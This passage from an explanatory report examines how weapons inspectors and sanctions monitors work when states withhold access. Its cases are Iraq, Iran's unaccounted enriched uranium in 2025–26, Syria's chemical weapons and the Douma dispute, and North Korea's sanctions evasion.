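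Even this imposed system relied heavily on Iraqi help. Officials escorted teams, cleared flights, answered questions and handed over weapons they had declared. Dillon judged that Iraq's cooperation with the nuclear inspectors was "essentially adequate" from late 1991 until August 1998. But he warned that an inspector can easily receive full cooperation by asking the wrong questions in the wrong places. Taylor thought even limited cooperation had produced substantial results. Without it, UNSCOM might still have exposed the biological programme from import records, but would have struggled to find and destroy tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

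### Inspectors with an army

In August 2002, when the inspectors had been gone for almost four years, Mathews and Charles Boyd, a retired American general, argued that if threats had opened sites to inspectors, a permanent threat might keep them open. They called their proposal "coercive inspections". The Council would create a multinational force, mostly American, with an armoured regiment on Iraq's border with Jordan, airborne troops in eastern Turkey and several brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Troops would accompany inspectors whenever the head of UNMOVIC asked for them. During a visit, no Iraqi aircraft could fly and no military vehicle could move in the surrounding region, and the force would attack any that did.

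In return the United States would promise not to invade while inspections were working. A serious incident or a pattern of obstruction would release it from the promise. Boyd expected the disarmament phase to take less than two years. Neither he nor Mathews wanted a fixed deadline, which Mathews thought would reward delay.

The plan dealt well with Iraq's favourite tactic, delaying inspectors. Officials could not have held a team backed by an armoured column in a car park for four days, and a ban on vehicles would have made it much harder to drive equipment away. Better protection against bugging would also have helped. But soldiers could not have told inspectors where to look. After 1992 most failed searches ended at an empty building, and by 2002 the buildings were empty because Iraq had no weapons left to hide. An armed team, like an unarmed one, would have found no weapons and no records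 to show where they had gone.

The promise not to invade was a further weakness. Mathews recognised that Iraq would have no reason to comply if it expected an attack anyway, and that Washington would have to be unambiguous about not invading. Yet she thought the United States could keep regime change as its declared policy. Boyd wanted a force that did not look like an invasion army but could quickly become one. Saddam would have had to let that force learn the layout of his bases and palaces, and trust a government that openly wanted to remove him.

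Nobody tried the full plan. The United States assembled an army around Iraq that winter, and the threat brought UNMOVIC the prompt access that UNSCOM had often lacked. But Washington did not promise to hold off while inspections were working. In early March 2003 Blix told the Council that he needed months, not years or weeks, to resolve the main remaining questions. The invasion began about two weeks later.

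## What can the nuclear inspectorate conclude when a state withholds access?

In Iraq, the IAEA's Action Team could demand entry anywhere because the Security Council had ordered it. Elsewhere, the agency depends on agreements that the state has signed. If a state stops honouring its agreement, the agency tells its 35-country Board of Governors, and the Board can report the case to the Council. It has done this with North Korea, which refused a special inspection in 1993, and with Iran, which has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear plants since June 2025.

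### Keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agree to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Each state declares its material and the design of every plant that handles it, then keeps accounts for inspectors to audit. For each part of a plant, the inspectors work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock.

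Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If inspectors measure 117 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken them, but a 1% error in weighing the receipts would come to 4 kg. Inspectors therefore check whether a gap is larger than measurement error could produce, so someone who takes small amounts over time might go undetected.

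Measuring everything on every visit would take too long, so inspectors seal the containers they have measured and put cameras in the rooms where the containers stand. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the film shows no movement, the old measurement is still valid. Inspectors call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. If the record is broken, they have to find the material and measure it again.

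The agency plans this work around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of such uranium within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026).

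### Looking beyond the declaration

Accounts, seals and cameras mainly test whether a declaration is correct, and do little to show whether it is complete. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, governments therefore drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary second agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it also reports on activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, and admits inspectors to a much wider range of places, often at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles may reveal that someone enriched uranium in a room that is now empty.

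The ordinary safeguards agreement allows the agency to request special inspections when a state's explanations and routine visits do not give it enough information. If the state refuses, the Board can declare access essential and urgent. It can also find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, and report the state to the Security Council on that ground without first proving a diversion.

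| What the state allows | The most the agency can conclude |
|---|---|
| Full access under both agreements, with no open questions | All nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use |
| Full access under the ordinary agreement only | The declared material remains in peaceful use |
| Access to some declared sites | The material at those sites is accounted for, with no conclusion about the rest |
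| No access | Some visible activity looks like the operation of a nuclear plant |

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. The next month it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods on a single occasion. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process, and wiped surfaces in the laboratory at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site.

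Two features of the samples contradicted the declaration. Separation removes americium from plutonium, and more then builds up slowly, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also differed from that in the declared plutonium, although waste and product from one batch of fuel should match. North Korea therefore had, or had once had, undeclared plutonium, but the inspectors could not tell whether the amount was a few grams or several kilograms.

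IAEA inspectors thought two sites near the laboratory held waste that could settle the question. American satellite images showed that North Korea had tried to disguise them. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider and to comply, but imposed no penalty.

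North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. A year later it unloaded its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history. An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze the plants under IAEA observation and put off the question of the missing plutonium. That question was still unresolved when North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty the following month.

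The inspectors proved that North Korea's declaration was false by analyzing samples from a site it had opened to them. A state that understood what the samples could reveal might never have let the inspectors in. The samples also established dates much more precisely than quantity. Quantity mattered more, because the declared 90 grams is only about a hundredth of what the agency counts as enough for one weapon.

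Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 to watch a shutdown and left in April 2009 at North Korea's demand. The agency has since followed the site mainly through satellite images, and it words its findings cautiously. In December 2023 it reported a strong flow of warm water from a new reactor's cooling system, consistent with the reactor having started up. In June 2025 it reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled a suspected enrichment plant elsewhere in the country. It regularly adds that it cannot confirm what the plants are doing without access. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons openly since 2006, so the agency does not have to decide whether its programme is peaceful, which is still the main question in Iran.

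### Ten weapons' worth of uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bomb designers usually want about 90%. According to the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to 60%. It had 440.9 kg of this uranium when Israel began bombing its nuclear plants on 13 June 2025.

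The figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate, though news reports often treat it as the last verified stock. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's own information and the plants' past operating records.

Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the stock would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick, if Iran enriched it further. The calculation is short:

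440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities.

Further enrichment leaves some uranium-235 behind in the waste, so "about ten" is a fair rounding. The result does not predict how many bombs Iran could build. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs less than 25 kg, and an inexperienced one might waste more.

The uranium is also easy to move. Iran stored it as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that centrifuges can process, and 440.9 kg of uranium in that form weighs about 650 kg. Handlers have to divide it among small cylinders to prevent an accidental chain reaction, but the whole stock would fit in a few trucks.

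### How the record broke

The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing started and by the end of June 2025 had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. By then the United States had attacked three nuclear facilities. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed plants, but they regained access to other sites for a while. They went back to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August 2025. In September Rafael Grossi, who leads the IAEA, agreed procedures in Cairo for inspections at all declared facilities. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution on its programme. Some visits continued after that. According to the February report, inspectors had visited each of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, except a power plant in early construction that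 contained no nuclear material.

Before the next war, Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites, sometimes after delay, but kept them out of every site that had been attacked, including those where it had stored its most highly enriched uranium. Both a government hiding that uranium and one afraid of another air raid on it would behave this way.

Inspections stopped again on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a new war against Iran. Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in early June and in September, and that plant has little bearing on the missing uranium.

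The agency has now missed the one-month target for highly enriched uranium many times over. In November Grossi reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency also could not locate 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels. In March it had estimated that a little over 200 kg of the 60% material was still at Isfahan, with more at Natanz, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026), but no inspector has checked either place.

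Even if Iran granted full access, inspectors might not be able to account for all of its uranium. Suppose Iran presented 300 kg and said that the other 140.9 kg lay under a collapsed tunnel or had leaked from broken cylinders. The missing uranium would contain about 85 kg of uranium-235, more than three significant quantities. Inspectors would have to dig, sample the rubble and compare Iran's account with its records, much as inspectors in Iraq had to look for weapons that Iraq had destroyed without witnesses. Some of the loss might remain unexplained even if Iran were telling the truth.

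### Which sites were struck in 2026

News reports conflict on whether the 2026 war brought new strikes on nuclear sites. The June report settles the question for the period up to 4 June, based on the IAEA's comparison of notifications from Iran with commercial satellite images.

| Site | What the agency recorded |
|---|---|
| Natanz | Damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant and to other buildings unrelated to nuclear work |
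| Bushehr | Damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor |
| Khondab | Severe damage to the heavy water plant, which does not count as a nuclear facility under safeguards |
| Fordow and Isfahan | No new strike |

Nuclear sites were hit again, but the recorded damage was narrower than some accounts suggest. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reported that Fordow and Isfahan had also been struck since the new war began, which the June report does not support. Fighting resumed after a short-lived memorandum signed by the United States and Iran in June. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, alleged that safeguarded facilities had then been bombed again, but he did not name them.

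### No repairs seen, and no conclusion on diversion

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that since June 2025 the agency had not identified any activity to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. He also said it had been unable to verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports both statements and notes that the first statement undercut President Donald Trump's case for the war he had begun in February. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had also told Congress that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability.

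Satellites can often detect the rebuilding of an enrichment hall, which takes cranes, concrete and months of traffic. Moving cylinders of enriched uranium takes only a few vehicles on one night, so satellites could miss it. A small group of centrifuges in an ordinary building might not be visible at all. The International Atomic Energy Agency has not been able to check Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot estimate how many centrifuges Iran now has.

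Grossi's October statement about repairs was also carefully worded. It means that analysts had recognised nothing as repair work, which is weaker than a finding that no work took place. In February the IAEA had seen activity at the damaged plants at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its purpose. It had also regularly seen vehicles at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The October statement is still useful evidence against the claim that Iran was quickly restoring its known plants.

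The agency's formal position in November was that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This means only that the agency can't certify compliance, though a hurried reader could mistake the double negative for an accusation. The statement would be just as true if every cylinder were still where Iran had left it.

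### The referral of September 2026

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, its first referral of Iran in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, while Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The grounds for the referral predated the war. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which Western officials suspect came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's first attack, the Board found Iran non-compliant because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully in explaining undeclared material and activities.

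The Board then waited 15 months to report that finding. In a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States said the Board had repeatedly deferred the report to give Iran time to change course. They called the referral a duty under the agency's statute and said it did not rule out a diplomatic settlement.

Najafi objected that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even 'one gram'" of material, and that non-compliance requires credible evidence of a breach. He was right that nobody had proved a diversion. But the breach the Board found was a failure to cooperate, and its evidence was years of correspondence and unanswered questions. In June 2025 the Board had separately found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, which is itself a ground for referral under the safeguards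 agreement.

The referral has had little practical effect. Russia and China could veto any new penalty, and both voted against the agenda when the Security Council met on 27 October. Iran also rejects the older Council resolutions that Western governments say came back into force in September 2025.

### Could inspections guide an attack?

Iran's main argument against readmitting inspectors is that their findings could help its enemies bomb it. A full report to the agency would list the current location, form and quantity of the enriched uranium. Inspectors at a bombed plant would also learn which halls had survived and how deep the damage went. An air force would want the same information before a second raid. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said in November 2026 that the agency's request was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La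 Nouvelle Tribune. He ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met.

Iranian officials can also point to the timing. The first war began the day after the Board's finding of June 2025, and the second began the day after the agency's report of 27 February 2026. After the first war, The National (2025) reported that Grossi "vigorously" rejected the idea that an IAEA report could set off military action. Governments plan air campaigns over months, so a report is unlikely to have caused either war, though one could supply a justification. The known strikes also don't suggest that the February report provided a target list. The report drew attention to the tunnels at Isfahan, but the agency had recorded no new strike there by June 2026, though the attackers may have had no weapon that could reach the tunnels.

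The legal version of the argument is less convincing. Najafi cited the treaty law rules on impossibility and fundamental change of circumstances, and said that Iran was unable to perform its obligations and had not suspended them. The agency did withdraw its inspectors before Iran passed its law, but the law suspended cooperation. Iran's letter of February 2026 also described normal safeguards as inconsistent with its "essential security considerations", which is a reason for choosing not to admit inspectors. Danger may make a visit to a bombed hall impossible, but Iran could write a report on its stock without sending anyone there.

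In reply, the four Western governments said that safeguards were not optional and that Iran could not suspend them on its own. Their statement did not mention the strikes. Grossi engaged more with the security problem. He told Iran in February that its cooperation could not depend on the removal of threats, but offered to negotiate how inspectors would work at the damaged sites. In November, after the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, he wrote to Iran that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

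The Western reply is legally strong but gives Iran little reason to comply. The United States, one of the governments demanding access, had bombed the sites, and its president was still talking about bombing them again. Confidentiality rules can't fully remove Iran's fear of another attack, because the agency reports its findings to a Board that includes the United States. Under such a threat, a state that had diverted nothing might well keep its uranium's location secret, so Iran's present refusal is weak evidence of diversion.

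The refusals before June 2025 need a different explanation. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, while it was pressing Washington to lift sanctions, so that decision could have been a bargaining move. Iran had also left questions about the uranium traces unanswered for years. It is harder to see what an innocent state would gain from that, unless it feared, as Iraq had, that confessing would bring further punishment.

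Secrecy and safeguards conflict most directly over a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the plant's design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran if visiting the site was too difficult. The new war started ten days later. In November the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any uranium.

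## What did investigators shut out of Syria and North Korea establish?

Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria never had a total they could trust, whereas inspectors in Iran had a recent figure for the enriched uranium they lost track of. Syria let inspectors destroy everything it had declared, but it hid other weapons and kept using poison gas. Investigators seldom reached the scene of an attack, but they still found good evidence of who was responsible for several attacks. The hidden weapons were discovered only after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. UN sanctions investigators could not enter North Korea, so they gathered evidence through the ports, banks and courts of other states.

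### What Syria declared and what it left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, in September 2013. A few weeks earlier, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Syria joined to avert threatened airstrikes, according to AP (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syrian troops drove them to the coast, and foreign ships had carried them away by mid-2014.

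The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, verified the destruction of those chemicals and of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list, but it has never accepted the declaration as complete. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents where Syria had declared none, as well as discrepancies in quantities. By 2021 their discoveries had led Syria to amend the declaration 17 times, according to Al-Bab (2021), a website on Middle Eastern politics.

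The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report from May, counts 26 disputed issues since 2014, of which Syria and the inspectors had resolved seven. The other 19 could involve large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

The dispute over the declaration was separate from the question of who was using chemical weapons, and different bodies handled the two.

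| Body | Active | What it had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team (OPCW) | 2014–2025, when another OPCW office took over its work | Whether Syria had declared its whole programme |
| Fact-Finding Mission (OPCW) | Since 2014 | Whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, without naming who |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism (UN and OPCW) | 2015–2017 | Who was responsible, in cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found use |
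| Investigation and Identification Team (OPCW) | Since 2018 | Who was responsible, in cases the joint mechanism had not reported on |

The joint mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two sulphur mustard attacks. It depended on the Security Council for its mandate, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three attempts to extend it in October and November 2017. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, meeting in a conference where Russia has no veto, voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW the task of identifying perpetrators. By January 2026 the OPCW's new team had named those responsible in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

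### Investigating an attack from a distance

Fighting made Khan Shaykhun too dangerous to visit, and neither the Fact-Finding Mission nor the joint mechanism went there. Investigators who cannot visit a site build a case from several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

- Survivors reach hospitals abroad, where doctors can take blood and urine, and local people bring out soil or dead animals. Two laboratories test each sample separately. The chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the sample, is complete only from the moment the OPCW receives it, so someone could have tampered with the sample earlier.
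- Fragments and craters can identify the weapon. From remains at Ltamenah, another town attacked with sarin in 2017, the OPCW's identification team recognised a type of Syrian aerial bomb called the M4000. But people often move fragments before anyone photographs them.
- Investigators interview witnesses separately and compare their accounts with medical records. Hospitals had recorded 57 patients from Khan Shaykhun as arriving before the attack took place. The joint mechanism could not tell whether this was poor record-keeping in the chaos or a sign of staging.
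- Buildings and shadows in a video can show where and when someone filmed it, and flight records can place an aircraft overhead. The suspected government holds the best flight records.
- Plume modelling uses the wind, the terrain and an assumed release of gas to calculate where people would have fallen ill. If the victims were somewhere else, the assumed release is probably wrong. A good match is weaker evidence, because different releases can produce similar patterns and nobody may have measured the wind in that street.

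Two findings reduced the custody problem at Khan Shaykhun. Samples that the Syrian government itself handed over from the town also contained sarin, so tampering by the opposition could not easily explain the result. The sarin also contained impurities that matched a precursor from Syria's declared stockpile, whose make-up the OPCW knew because Syria had surrendered it in 2014. Syria's earlier cooperation helped investigators identify its sarin three years later, when they could not get to the town.

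A chemical match shows where the sarin probably came from, but not who released it. The crater suggested a bomb dropped from the air, and no rebel group had an air force. The joint mechanism relied on the crater and on evidence of Syrian aircraft nearby to determine who was responsible.

The OPCW's teams report a finding when they have "reasonable grounds" to believe it. Commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires. The joint mechanism instead graded its evidence as sufficient, substantial or overwhelming.

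The quality of the work also varied. Sellström, who advised the joint mechanism, estimates that each of its two one-year mandates allowed about six months of effective investigation. He also says that some investigators thought the culprit was obvious from the start and refused to consider other explanations. This is serious criticism from an insider, and it gives outsiders a reason to look for independent evidence behind each finding.

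### Douma

The most disputed case is the attack of 7 April 2018 on Douma, a besieged rebel-held town near Damascus. Dozens of people died in an apartment building, and witnesses blamed gas cylinders dropped from a helicopter. The rebels surrendered the next day. A week after the attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. The Fact-Finding Mission first reached the scene on 21 April. By then, local people had buried the dead, and Syrian and Russian forces had controlled the area for days.

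The mission found a yellow cylinder at each of two buildings, and chlorinated compounds that can form when chlorine reacts with materials such as wood. It found no trace of a nerve agent. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It had no mandate to say who, but a cylinder dropped from the air would point to the government.

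That May, an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had been to Douma, leaked to the public. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. A second inspector objected that an earlier draft report had played down both the small amounts of chlorinated compounds the laboratories had found and the doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. Russia and Syria cited both men to support their claim that rebels had staged the attack.

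The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, that Henderson had played a minor supporting role and had worked from incomplete information. The second inspector had never gone to Douma, and he left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. This explains why the two men might have been wrong, but it does not show an error in Henderson's engineering. An open technical exchange would have been more convincing than an account of the two men's roles and access to information.

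The identification team established much more in January 2023. It concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, and that the gas had killed 43 people it could name. The team had examined data from 70 samples and statements from 66 witnesses, and had modelled the impact of the cylinders and the spread of the gas. It also investigated the theory that rebels had staged the attack, and found nothing concrete to support it.

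This is a strong circumstantial case, and anyone who argues for staging now has to explain the bodies, the damage, the chemistry and the flights together. Outsiders still cannot check all of it, since some witnesses are anonymous and some information came from governments in confidence. Nobody can examine the cylinders again either. Syria told the OPCW in July 2021 that an Israeli air raid had destroyed them at a site some 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last seen them, although the OPCW had told Syria not to move them.

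After Assad's fall, medical workers who had treated victims in Douma told the news agency AFP that his officials had pressured them to deny the attack. This weakens the testimony that Syria and Russia had relied on. But a new government can also pressure witnesses, so the workers' account should count for less than the physical evidence.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice visits, called challenge inspections, that suit this kind of dispute. Any member can demand one, and the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. In almost 30 years, no government is known to have requested one.

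The timetable may be part of the reason. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site's perimeter, so it could have five days in all. The team can watch the exits for part of that time, but a government that expected a challenge could move a few dozen bombs before the team arrived.

A challenge inspection also carries risks for the government that requests it. That government would have to name a site, which could reveal an intelligence source, and if inspectors found nothing there, the accused state could claim to be innocent everywhere. In Syria, inspectors would also have needed the army they were investigating to escort them through a war zone. Governments used the special OPCW teams instead, which had weaker rights of entry but could work from abroad.

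A right can deter even when it is unused, but this one does not seem to have deterred Syria. A request would at least have put any refusal on record.

### What turned up after Assad

Syria's new government invited the OPCW back in early 2025. The organisation had a list of more than 100 suspected locations besides the 26 that Assad's government had declared. By May 2026 its inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, about one in six if all of them were on those two lists. They had dug up corroded barrels containing chemical warfare agent and judged that at least four of the locations might belong in the declaration.

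Inspectors made the largest find that month, at several undeclared sites in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria. They found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's delegation counted 54 bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 munitions like those used in Ghouta, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026).

The new government has an interest in blaming the old one, so its comparison of the weapons with those used in past attacks needs an independent check. It has some support from the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who also told the Security Council that the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). If the bombs match the fragments from Ltamenah, that is good evidence that investigators interpreted the fragments correctly in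 2020 without visiting the town.

The finds also justify the OPCW's long refusal to accept Syria's declaration. At least some of the gaps in it concealed real weapons, whereas similar gaps in Iraq's paperwork had concealed none. Inspectors working from documents and samples could not reliably tell which kind of gap they were looking at. They had correctly concluded that Syria was hiding something, but had not located the bombs in more than a decade of questions.

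In June 2026 Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities, a newly discovered chemical, and empty munitions to its declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen Syria destroy since 2014, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). The bombs were empty, so destroying them gives little information about the missing chemical agents. On 23 November Syria announced that it had also destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, Shatta reported for the Syrian state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

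Even with a willing host, inspectors cannot count on reaching every site or finding it intact. Regional fighting forced OPCW staff to leave Syria for several weeks on 17 March 2026. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them, and the army opened an investigation. Israel bombed suspected stocks soon after Assad fell, which may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. Officials also face landmines and records that the old government hid or burned.

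Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). He is probably right, because if Assad's air force used undeclared sarin in an attack and kept no record, inspectors would have nothing to count.

Governments have acted without certainty. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW because it had not met three demands, including resolving every open issue in its declaration. In May 2026 Syria had still met none of them. The Executive Council nevertheless restored its rights on 9 July, under a decision that let the Council take progress into account. The Council judged that the new government deserved support, although the OPCW had still not certified the declaration.

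### Following North Korean cargo through other countries

No change of government has given investigators access to North Korea's files on its trade. After the country's second nuclear test in 2009, the Security Council set up a panel of experts to report on violations of its sanctions, which eventually covered arms, coal, oil, banking and workers sent abroad. The panel could not work inside North Korea, but smuggled goods have to pass through places where others keep records.

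Panama stopped the freighter *Chong Chon Gang* in July 2013 on its way from Cuba and found two fighter aircraft and missile parts under thousands of tonnes of sugar. The panel's experts examined the cargo and the ship's papers, which included instructions for making a false declaration at the canal. Cuba said it was sending the weapons to North Korea for repair and would get them back. The panel still found a violation, because the sanctions also banned repair work.

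Chinpo Shipping, a Singapore company, had paid about $72,000 for the ship's passage through the canal. A Singapore court convicted the company of breaching sanctions rules and of sending money without a licence. In 2017 a higher court overturned the sanctions conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the payment could have helped North Korea's nuclear programme. The panel had proved that the shipment broke the UN embargo, but that did not settle whether the company had committed a particular crime.

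Smuggling at sea is harder to trace because crews switch off their tracking transponders, paint on false names and pass cargo from one ship to another. Front companies can hide a ship's owner, but they still have to register somewhere. The panel compared satellite photographs with port records, ship registers and insurance papers to identify the ships and their owners.

Totals are much less certain than single cases. Since 2017 the Council has limited North Korea's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. Suppose satellites show 100 deliveries by tankers that can each carry 15,000 barrels. If the tankers are a third full, they bring 500,000 barrels and North Korea is exactly at the limit. If they are 90% full, they bring 1.35 million. The photographs prove that tankers called, but the size of the breach depends on a guess about what was inside them. (Any delivery by a secret transfer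 at sea breaks the rules by itself, however small it is.)

Some of the panel's last evidence came from Ukraine, where its experts examined debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January 2024 and identified it as North Korean. If Russia fired the missile, as Ukraine said, it had violated an arms embargo it had voted for. Russia had already vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March, with China abstaining, and the mandate ended on 30 April.

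### A monitor without the United Nations

Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to fill the gap. It has reported on North Korea's military trade with Russia and on North Korea's cyber activities. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) covers North Korean workers abroad. The sanctions required other countries to send those workers home by the end of 2019.

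The eleven governments' *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Korean workers are still abroad, in at least 17 countries. They earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, and North Korea confiscated nearly all of their wages. The estimate for China alone runs from 20,000 to 70,000, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the low and high totals. Even the lowest total would be a large violation. Finding out whether the true number is nearer the top would require Chinese payrolls or visa records.

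The team takes its information from the participating governments and from public sources. It says it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it uses, but it has high confidence in its conclusions. It warned 35 countries before publication and printed the replies that contained something new. This is a useful safeguard because it gives governments a chance to offer any innocent explanation they know of.

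The MSMT lacks two advantages that the UN panel had. The Council had called on all member states to cooperate with the panel, and the panel included Russian and Chinese experts, whose signatures on a finding made it hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. Those experts also slowed the panel down and sometimes softened its reports. The MSMT can publish without approval from Moscow or Beijing, but all its members are rivals of North Korea or allies of its rivals. They decide which intelligence to release, and readers cannot see what they have left out.

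North Korea says the team is illegitimate because it stands outside the United Nations, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. It also dismissed the labour report as a fabrication, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026). The complaint about legal standing is accurate but has no bearing on whether a named worker is at a named factory. One confirmed work crew is enough to show that a host country is breaking the rule, but a lack of reports may mean only that none of the eleven governments has looked there.

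In October 2026 the eleven governments and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The eleven have also urged the Security Council to restore the old panel at its former strength, but Russia could use its veto again.

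## How far can satellites and seismometers replace inspectors?

The satellite photographs of tankers in North Korea showed that ships had called there, but not how much oil they carried. Remote monitoring of nuclear weapons has a similar limit. The United States can count Russia's missile silos from orbit, but it is far less certain how many warheads are inside them.

### What outsiders can observe

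An activity is easiest to monitor from outside if it is large, stays in one place, looks like nothing else and takes a long time to set up. It also helps if the activity releases something that crosses borders, such as a shock wave or a radioactive gas.

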